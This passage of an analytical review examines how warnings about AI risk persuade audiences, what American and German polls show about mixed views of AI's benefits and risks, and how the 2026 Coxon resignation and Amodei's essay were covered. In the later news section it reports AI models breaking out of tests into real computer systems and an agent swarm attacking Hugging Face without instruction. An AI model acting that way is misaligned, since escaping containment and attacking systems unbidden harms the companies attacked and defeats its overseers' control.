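| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The objections evidently did not cancel out the talk's effect on newcomers. This fits the finding that messages raising and answering objections are at least as persuasive as one-sided ones, although this audience did not hear a one-sided version. Experts may have given the objections more weight, but only two of them changed their answers.

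Several things other than the arguments could have raised the estimates. There was no control group, and people who had just spent an hour with Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early because the talk did not convince them. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Those who had just heard many new arguments might have decided that they used to know very little, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade.

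Soares also co-wrote the study. The study gives some support to his view that people will listen to a blunt warning, but it didn't include a milder talk for comparison, so it can't show that bluntness works better. The audience was also unusual, because 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

People's estimates rose, and so did their confidence in them, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among those who had known only a little about the subject, confidence rose by 0.80. The researchers interpret this as a sign of clearer understanding. But AI researchers still disagree widely about the same probability, and a speaker who wants to convey that uncertainty might not want newcomers to become much more confident in their estimates.

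### People who already know the subject

Experts' views were also hard to change in another study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. They rated nine statements about AI, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short text.

Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings: an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change could have been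 due to chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the baseline did.

Field thinks this reflects two settled views of AI, as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. That is plausible, but the study was too small to show that warnings don't affect experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a comparison between two texts has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 0.85 times the typical spread of answers. The effects of the cobot articles were all less than half that size.

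Some of the experts' comments help explain why a text might fail. Several objected to forecasts that just extend a line on a graph, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" without evidence. Readers rated Russell's explanation the most convincing of the texts. These reactions suggest that experts want reasons they can check.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned. Among the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that ignorance of such ideas may cause some of the scepticism. But the correlation between knowing this idea and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), and sceptics may have less reason to read about AI safety.

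The experts' survey answers also suggest mixed opinions. Before the reading, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

### Benefits, risks and remedies in one place

*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) comes closer to a full message about AI than any of these texts. The Atlas is an interactive tool that shows uses of facial recognition, their benefits and risks, and ways to reduce those risks. In a test with 140 Americans, half used the Atlas and half used a baseline version. About 53% of Atlas users thought their version gave a comprehensive view of risks, benefits and ways to reduce the risks, compared with 32% of baseline users. Atlas users also found their version easier to use and spent longer with it.

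So people can notice and appreciate a presentation that includes all three. But nearly half of the Atlas users did not find it comprehensive, and those who did may not have understood it. In their comments, 19 people wanted more detail, and 20 said or showed that the tool was little help to someone who already had strong opinions about facial recognition. A current use of facial recognition is also easier to describe than a catastrophe that might happen in 20 years.

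To test whether mentioning AI's benefits keeps a warning from lowering readers' ratings of those benefits, researchers could divide readers into four groups. One would read nothing about AI, one only about its benefits, one only about its risks, and one about both. The invented results below show how the groups might then rate AI's benefits from 0 to 10.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits not mentioned** | 6 | 5 |
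| **Benefits mentioned** | 7 | 7 |

Here the warning lowers the rating by one point when it stands alone and has no effect when it comes with an account of the benefits. If the last figure were 6 instead of 7, the warning would lower the rating by one point in both cases. Readers of the combined text would then give the same rating as people who had read nothing, and a researcher who compared only those two groups would wrongly conclude that the warning had no effect on perceived benefit.

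Such an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in perceived benefit as small as the one between the cobot articles. It would need even more to show that the effect of the warning depended on whether the text mentioned benefits.

They would also need better comprehension questions than Hou and colleagues used. After reading the Doomsday packet, 97 of 100 people got at least seven of nine multiple-choice questions right. They could recall, for instance, that Hinton consoles himself by thinking that someone else would have done his work. No question asked whether Hinton also sees benefits in AI, so a reader could get full marks while believing that he sees none.

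## Surveys of what the public thinks about AI

How people react to a message about AI depends partly on what they already believe. A writer with a mixed belief has less to explain if many readers already expect both large benefits and serious harm. Polls are the best evidence of what readers expect, but many pollsters ask only for a single overall judgment, and the results depend heavily on the answers offered.

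### One public, several verdicts

ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026 and found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Three weeks earlier, Ipsos had asked 1,277 adults a similar question for Reuters, and 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society while 11% thought it was a positive thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

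Americans appeared four times as favourable in the ABC poll as in the Reuters poll three weeks earlier, probably because half of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or gave no answer, whereas nearly everyone in the ABC poll picked a side. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that asked similar questions: one by the Pew Research Center, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll by YouGov (2026) and Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025).

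| Pollster and date | Question, in brief | Positive | Negative | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 52% | 37% took the middle answer |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Does AI do more good or more harm? | 9% | 39% | 52% equal amounts |
| Ipsos for Reuters, September 2026 | Is AI's impact on society positive or negative? | 11% | 39% | 50% unsure or no answer |
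| YouGov, March 2026 | Will AI's effects on society be positive or negative? | 16% | 47% | 27% equally both |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 34% | 55% | 11% no opinion |
| Napolitan News Service, December 2025 | Are AI programs like ChatGPT good or bad for America? | 41% | 40% | 14% neither, 6% not sure |
| Ipsos for ABC and the *Post*, October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% | 57% | almost none |

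The positive share varies more (9% to 42%) than the negative share (39% to 57%), so the form of the question seems to affect the apparent number of optimists most. Between the two Ipsos polls, the positive share rose by 31 points and the negative share by 18. If the samples were otherwise alike, people without a firm opinion leaned towards "good" when they had to choose.

The polls in this comparison also differ in date, sample and subject, so it is not a survey experiment. The subject can affect the answers because a person may, for example, expect AI to harm society but help her in daily life.

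A middle answer is also hard to interpret. In the earlier example, A rated AI's benefits at 9 and its risks at 8, while B rated them at 2 and 1. Both could tell Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and so could someone who has never thought about it. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 20% of respondents said the benefits and drawbacks for society were about equal and another 19% said they didn't know, so much of any large middle group may have no view.

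A neutral option can attract many people too. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April 2026 poll of registered voters in which 30% said AI hurts their own lives, 26% said it helps and 43% said it makes no difference. Yet when the same voters had to give an overall opinion of AI, 43% were favourable and 54% unfavourable, leaving only about 3% who were neither.

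The Napolitan question was unusual because it named ChatGPT, a product many people have used. This may have made respondents think of a helpful tool instead of robots or mass unemployment. Pew's researchers also gave examples in 2021, when they introduced their question by describing programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, but they have since dropped this description. People who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Opinion probably did become more negative, but dropping the examples could explain some of the change.

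Roser is right that all five of his surveys found more negative than positive views, but his title overstates this. In the same collection, Quinnipiac found people almost evenly split on whether AI would do more harm (45%) or more good (43%) in health care, and the ABC poll found a similar split on AI's effect on them personally.

He includes only surveys that recruit people at random and leaves out online panels that anyone can join. To warn about such panels, he cites a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the share was 3%. YouGov's respondents sign up themselves, so its figures need more caution, although its results on AI are broadly similar to those of the other surveys.

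### Bad for society, fine for me

In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Answers about its effect on society were much less favourable. Fox News found the same gap among registered voters in November 2025, when 50% called AI good in day-to-day life but 37% called it good for society.

For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky, and then how beneficial, AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. Nearly half (48.6%) chose one of the top two of five answers for risk to society, but only 24.1% did so for risk to themselves. For benefits, the figures were almost the same, at 25.5% for society and 25.3% for themselves. People therefore expected about as much good from AI for themselves as for society, but much less harm.

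Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, while only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. These views can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but most workers would keep theirs.

Extinction is different because it would affect everyone. Someone who expects it and still calls AI good for herself is probably thinking of the tools she uses today. Questions about personal effects may therefore measure present convenience more than long-term expectations. Ng's advice to win trust with useful applications may also have limits, since people can find AI useful and still expect it to damage society.

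### Asking about each risk and benefit

The ABC poll also included separate questions about particular effects. The table shows the percentage of respondents who saw a "high risk" of each harm or a "big chance" of each benefit as AI grows.

| Harm | High risk | Benefit | Big chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Everyday tasks become easier | 34% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | The US dominates AI technology | 30% |
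| People can't make decisions without AI | 62% | People become more productive | 20% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | AI creates many new jobs | 13% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% | | |

About as many people saw a high risk of AI causing extinction as saw a big chance of it making everyday tasks easier. They may not have considered the two equally likely, because someone might call a 5% chance of extinction high but a 5% chance of easier housework negligible.

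The list of benefits also omits medicine, which is prominent in Amodei's hopes for AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, people thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs but still expected it to create more problems than it solves. A survey that asks about jobs and productivity but not new treatments can easily miss the benefit that people with mixed beliefs value most.

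Polls on extreme risks also get very different results. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That may be true, but someone could be very concerned whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The 33% in the ABC poll who saw a high risk are probably a better guide to how many people consider extinction a serious possibility, though neither question asked for a probability.

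The research organisation Rethink Priorities found an early sign of mixed beliefs in 2023. According to Wilson's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its American respondents generally expected AI to do more good than harm but saw a real chance of extinction within 50 years. About 22% considered extinction moderately likely, yet 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI risks. Because these results cover the whole sample, the optimists and the people who feared extinction could be mostly different people.

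### What people mean by "high risk"

People who call AI risky often have harms other than catastrophe in mind. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57% of respondents rated AI's risks to society as high or very high and were asked to explain why in their own words. The most common main reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Next came damage to accurate information (18%), difficulty controlling AI (17%) and crime or other malicious uses (11%).

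So only about 10% of all adults both rated the risks high and gave control as their main reason. More may have worried about control, since Pew asked for only one main reason. Even so, if a writer warns only that AI is "dangerous", many readers will probably think of children who never learn to solve problems by themselves.

The 25% who saw high benefits most often mentioned efficiency (41%), then expanded human and technological abilities, including faster medical progress (23%). Pew's Eileen Yam told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the answers about risk mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She could not recall any film that portrayed a smartphone as sinister. However, the two films do not explain why real AI systems might become hard to control.

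### Slow down, but don't stop

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Labow's (2026) report for the AP-NORC Center. Of 2,140 adults questioned in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Boston 25 News). In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said it was too fast and 2% said it was too slow.

Very few people in the CBS survey wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China, but most also wanted to slow it down. These wishes conflict unless China slows down too or people want limits only on the riskiest work. CBS did not publish an explanation, and the two answers may come from partly different people.

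The second wish is close to Karnofsky's "competition" frame, but it seems to weaken when people have to set priorities. In the September Reuters poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% preferred to stay ahead of other countries. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC survey called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. However, Karnofsky worried most about government officials, whose views polls of the public don't measure.

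Someone who wants AI's benefits but fears its harms has reason to prefer slowing down to a ban, but someone who simply dislikes AI may also support slowing down. Eom and colleagues' survey results suggest that many people are not simply hostile to AI. While 26.5% agreed to some degree that creating AI is wrong whatever its potential benefits, 49.5% disagreed, and 61.2% supported research involving AI.

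Some respondents told reporters about both the benefits and the harms they see in AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about its effects on children. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* retells a *Washington Post* story about Mariah Arlt, a 33-year-old mother in Missouri who found AI very useful in a legal dispute over housing. She had also mistaken AI-generated videos for real ones and felt deceived, and she doesn't want her children to use AI in place of human contact. Either woman might call AI good or bad if a pollster made her choose.

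### Opinion since 2023

Attitudes in the United States improved for a time and then worsened. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Most of that rise could have come from people who previously had no opinion, because the share with no opinion fell by seven points while the share expecting more good fell by only four.

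Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's impact on society since March 2026. The share of people who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest level so far. With about 1,300 people in a sample, a three-point monthly change can easily be chance, though newspapers may report it as growing alarm. The longer trends from Gallup and Quinnipiac are better evidence of how opinion is changing.

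Young adults' views have changed most. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports rising concern in this group and connects it with jobs. Familiarity with AI has risen at the same time but has not reassured them.

Democrats and Republicans may also be starting to divide over AI's risks. Eom and colleagues found almost no gap in October 2025, when 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans put the risk to society in the top two categories. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September 2026. The surveys used different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. If the divide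 is real, readers are more likely to take from a balanced text only the half that suits their side, as Kahan found with nanotechnology.

### German ratings of risk and benefit

Opinions about AI vary by country. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) cites a 2021 survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was common in the United States, Canada and Australia, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its findings may no longer hold.

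A survey by Brauner and colleagues shows how people combine AI's risks and benefits into an overall judgment. They surveyed 1,100 adults chosen to resemble the German population. Each person read 15 statements, picked at random from 71, about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be and how positive or negative they would find it overall. The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100% to +100%.

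The average rating was +35% for risk, −5% for benefit and −20% for overall value. People considered medical diagnosis the most useful development (+32%) and misuse by criminals the riskiest (+68%). Statements with higher risk ratings tended to have lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.52. The correlation between each person's average risk and benefit ratings was −0.64.

Parts of the survey's design could have strengthened the correlation of −0.64, so it may overstate how often Germans who fear AI also see little use in it. Many statements describe outcomes that are good or bad by definition, such as better health or criminal misuse, so they score high on one scale and low on the other. Because each person saw a different set of 15 statements, someone who happened to get many alarming ones would have a high average for risk and a low one for benefit, whatever she thought of AI in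 general.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, used the same answers to estimate how much each rating counts in the overall verdict. With all ratings on a scale from −1 to +1, the equation for the public is

value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Benefit therefore has about twice the weight of risk. On this scale, A's ratings become +0.8 for benefit and +0.6 for risk, which give her a value of about +0.31. B's ratings become −0.6 and −0.8, which give −0.17. A is now fairly favourable to AI and B slightly unfavourable, whereas subtracting risk from benefit put them at the same point. If the equation also held for Americans, many people who expect both great benefits and great harm would call AI "good" when they had to choose. That would fit the lean towards "good" in the comparison of the two Ipsos polls.

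However, the equation describes differences between people's average ratings of specific statements, so it may not predict how one person would judge AI as a whole. Benefit may also have the greater weight partly because of the wording, since "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87.

### Experts and the public

The 2025 paper also compares the German public with 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them in Germany. The experts rated the same kinds of statements on the same scales.

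| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood within ten years | +25% | +13% |
| Average risk | +19% | +35% |
| Average benefit | +15% | −5% |
| Average overall value | −4% | −20% |
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | +0.62 | +0.70 |

The experts saw more benefit and less risk than the public did, and their estimates of the two were less closely connected. An expert who rated AI as risky was therefore less likely than a member of the public to consider it useless. As a result, an expert who writes only about risk may not expect readers to infer that AI has little benefit. The experts also gave risk less weight, so they might call AI good on balance when a member of the public with the same two ratings would hesitate.

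Expertise may not explain the whole gap. About four in five experts were men, and the experts' median age was 36, compared with 51 for the public. Older Germans tended to see more risk and less benefit, so a younger public sample might have been closer to the experts. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and by inviting about 450 people, many of whom did not take part.

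The public and the experts largely agreed on which developments were more likely than others, with a correlation of 0.73. But the public thought "AI will destroy humanity" and AI escaping human control were more likely than the experts did, while the experts thought AI improving health was more likely than the public did. Many people already think extinction is possible but may not know why experts worry about it, so a campaigner may do better to explain those reasons than to introduce the idea.

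Pew found similar gaps in the United States, where it surveyed more than 5,000 adults and about 1,000 AI experts for several reports. According to Wiblin's summary, 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. Experts may therefore overestimate how much everyday experience with AI their readers can draw on, although some readers probably use AI without noticing.

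### How many people are ambivalent?

Pew's 2025 survey, which asked Americans to rate AI's risks and benefits separately, gives the most direct count of people who see both as high. In it, 57% rated the risks as high or very high, 25% rated the benefits that way, and 15% rated both that way. If the two ratings were unrelated, about 14% would have rated both that way. Among people who saw high benefits, 60% also saw high risks, compared with 56% of everyone else, so seeing high benefits in AI barely predicts whether an American also sees high risks.

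If the American ratings followed a bell curve and had the German correlation of −0.64, only about 5% to 9% of people would have rated both the benefits and the risks high, depending on how one counts those who were unsure. The true correlation between single ratings of AI's benefits and risks may be closer to the −0.12 that Finucane and colleagues found when students rated one item without a time limit. Most Americans who rated the risks high also did not rate the benefits low. Only 18% of Pew's respondents rated the benefits low, so even if all of them rated the risks high, they would be less than a third of those who did.

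For other surveys, the published totals give only limits on how many people had mixed views. Quinnipiac asked separately how excited and how concerned people were, and 35% were at least somewhat excited while 80% were at least somewhat concerned. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both, and at most 35% could have been. Because 18% were not concerned, at most 18% could have been neither excited nor concerned. The same arithmetic works for Eom and colleagues' ratings of society.

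| Survey | What counts as ambivalent | Ambivalent | Low on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | rates both risk and benefit high | 15% | at most 6% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | at least somewhat excited and concerned | 15–35% | at most 18% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | finds AI at least somewhat risky and beneficial | 61–75% | at most 14% |

Estimates of how common ambivalence is depend mainly on how strong the two opinions must be to count. Most Americans see at least some risk and some benefit to society from AI, but perhaps one in seven sees a lot of both. Eom and colleagues treat the many answers of "somewhat beneficial" as a sign of ambivalence about the benefits. This is doubtful, because a person who expects moderate benefits has given a clear answer, and whether she is ambivalent depends on what she thinks of the risks.

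Fewer people are indifferent about AI's effect on society. In any of these surveys, at most 18% gave low answers to both questions, not counting those who were unsure. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, based on a poll from early March 2026, found that only 12% thought AI would change the way Americans live little or not at all. The 43% who later told Fox News that AI makes no difference to their own lives may still expect it to change the country.

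People who say they know more about AI are more likely to be both excited and concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44% of those who said they knew a great deal were at least somewhat excited and 79% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 23% were both. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, only 12% were at least somewhat excited, so at most 12% were both. Knowing more may lead people to see both benefits and risks, or people who see both may read more about AI.

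The ambivalence formula would give a more exact count, but it requires each person's two ratings, not just the totals. Pollsters have these ratings and could publish them in a single table of risk ratings against benefit ratings. Brauner and colleagues have put their German data online, so other researchers could already calculate a score for every participant.

Even such a table would leave out timing. Fox News came closest to asking about it in its March poll, in which 47% of voters found AI at least somewhat useful in their day-to-day lives and 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The two shares add up to 99%, so anywhere from none to 47% of voters could have given both answers.

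## News coverage and the public warnings of 2026

Most people learn from the news what AI developers hope and fear. Researchers have analysed large collections of articles to find out how journalists present AI. In September 2026, people inside the industry issued a series of warnings, and particular messages can be traced from their authors to headline writers and politicians.

### Counting hopes and fears in the news

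News about AI used to be mostly favourable, though it was becoming slightly more negative, according to most of the earlier studies reviewed in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). Journalists tended to write positively about AI in business, health care and education. Negative stories covered subjects such as bias, job losses and loss of control.

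Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. They used a program to label the situation described in each of 49,120 sentences about AI. If a sentence reported that artists were warning people against AI-generated images, the program would label it as a warning and record who gave it and what it was about, details that a count of positive and negative words would miss.

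Media attention to AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's release. Journalists associated AI more closely with danger and gave more space to experts and political leaders. The researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused these changes. They analyzed sentences individually, so they could not tell how many articles were balanced. In their data, one article that mentioned both a cancer test and losing control of AI would look the same as two articles that each mentioned only one.

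A larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used an AI model to read 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model identified 32,439 articles that described an effect of AI, good or bad, and listed harms from 16,312 of them. If those counts are right, at most about half of the articles about AI's effects could have described both benefits and harms. The real share may be much lower, because the researchers did not count benefits. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls.

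They found harms to society most often, followed by harms to people's legal rights. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental ones. The mix also varied with the news outlet's political leaning.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) offer a more recent analysis in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, although their data end in 2024. They studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, along with 57 interviews with people who work on AI, and found three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on familiar frames. They also cite Gilardi and colleagues, who list "balanced risks" as one of four narratives in AI news, alongside existential risk, immediate social risks and the case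 for going faster.

Long interviews let speakers say more than news articles do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the conclusions that guests reached on Lex Fridman's technology podcast and the reasoning behind them. They also tested whether one person could consistently hold both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion on the same topic.

| Topic | Optimistic conclusions | Pessimistic | Neutral | Opposing pairs that contradict each other |
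|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 16 | 82% |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 18 | 37% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 33 | 26% |

Most of the opposing conclusions about jobs were therefore compatible. Most of those about existential risk were not, but they were only about the danger, so a person can still consistently believe that AI has both benefits and risks.

The guests' disagreements about existential risk seldom came from differences in values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence might settle those questions, but a listener who remembers only that one is an optimist and the other a pessimist has missed them. These results come from a single podcast, and human coders checked the AI models'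 work for only 30 speakers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social media site X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* soon reported 142 million views on X alone. View counts can overstate readership, since one person can see a post several times or scroll past it.

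Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* gives a full account of what Coxon wrote. He said that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought Anthropic understood the danger but felt it had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He thought preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

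Coxon gave a date, a cause and a possible remedy, but said little about benefits, so journalists were not solely responsible if readers came away thinking only of danger. EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* points out that he was not arguing that AI has no benefits.

The Free Press Journal put the possible deaths in its headline and the hope of coordination near the end of the article. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* used its headline to attribute to Coxon himself the claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but in the sentence it drew on, he was reporting what AI developers believe. Both headlines kept the word "could" and the date, which people might expect editors to cut first. A date only a few years away makes a headline more dramatic, so editors might have been more likely to cut "in a few decades".

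The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives* quotes a user who complained that Coxon had used the attention to offer "zero solutions". Coxon did make proposals, but the first post contained none of them. The user may have seen only that post, or may have thought the proposals too weak to count.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and stayed at the company, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to EURweb, this was his personal estimate, not a company forecast. The median answer among researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey was similar, at 10%, though that question also covered a permanent loss of human power and set no ten-year limit.

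Axios notes that Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years, and thinks Coxon's had more effect because of their tone and timing. This gives some support to Soares's case for bluntness. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private, as Soares had claimed. But his posts came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, so the same words might have had little effect a year earlier. People may also listen more closely to someone who has just given up his job.

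### Amodei's essay and the politicians' replies

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that sets out a mixed belief in its first two paragraphs. Amodei begins with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He then lists risks including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and writes that Anthropic has struggled with this "duality of risk and benefit" since it began.

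Two developments had persuaded Amodei that companies must slow down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He therefore expected the danger to arrive before most of the cures. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek international cooperation. He said he did not want to halt progress.

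Accounts differed in how much of this they kept. The headline of Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* mentioned only the slowdown, but the article listed the benefits and then the risks. Its highlights included the date for the cures but not the 6 to 12 months for the swarm, so readers could easily have got the order of the two wrong. Reece's short blog post *Pacing the frontier* (2026) preserved the mixed belief with just one quoted sentence on the benefits and one on the risks. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), a report from the American public broadcaster NPR, described the risks and the proposals but none of the medical or economic benefits. It covered a political dispute about slowing down, in which the cures had little part.

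President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". By 14 September he had pushed back against calls for safety regulation three times in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, asked for "balance", by which he meant that companies should take the lead on safety because emergency regulation would lose the race to China.

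These replies fit Karnofsky's fear that officials who hear about AI's power will think first about competition. But the warnings may not have caused this reaction, because the Trump administration was already keen to win the race. Senator Ted Cruz is a counterexample. He is one of the loudest advocates of beating China, yet Axios reports that he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary.

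Other politicians were more alarmed. Senator Chris Murphy said companies were racing blindly to build a "death machine", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Each politician emphasised the part of the message that supported a policy he already favoured or was considering. Hardly anyone quoted in these reports discussed Amodei's main question, which was how to get the cures while avoiding the catastrophe.

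The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* also saw Amodei's proposal as part of a race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the newspaper described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Johnson, by contrast, thought that stopping would let China overtake the United States. A writer who wants both countries to worry about a shared danger may therefore have to explain what each would gain from a slowdown.

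### "Then why are you racing to build it?"

Axios compares two people's experience of AI. A typical manager uses it as a search engine and to write better emails, and doesn't understand the excitement. An Anthropic data scientist works with rapidly improving models all day, then spends the evening discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. AI companies have to explain both experiences to the public, and people distrust both explanations. They doubt that today's AI will transform their lives because they have used it for tasks like writing emails. When a company warns that future AI may be dangerous, they ask why the company is building it, and according to Axios, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

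Critics who call Amodei a hypocrite accept that he may believe in the danger but think he should act on it by stopping. Those who call him a salesman doubt that he believes it, or think he exaggerates it to make his product seem powerful. Quartz wrote that his January essay on AI's dangers also read "as a positioning statement", and Alberto reports that some people saw the September essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

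In experiments on other subjects, people usually found authors who mentioned points against their own position more trustworthy. A company that warns about its own product should benefit from this. But the effect probably depends on people seeing the warning as a concession. If they think the company is calling its product dangerous to advertise how powerful it is, the warning looks like self-praise.

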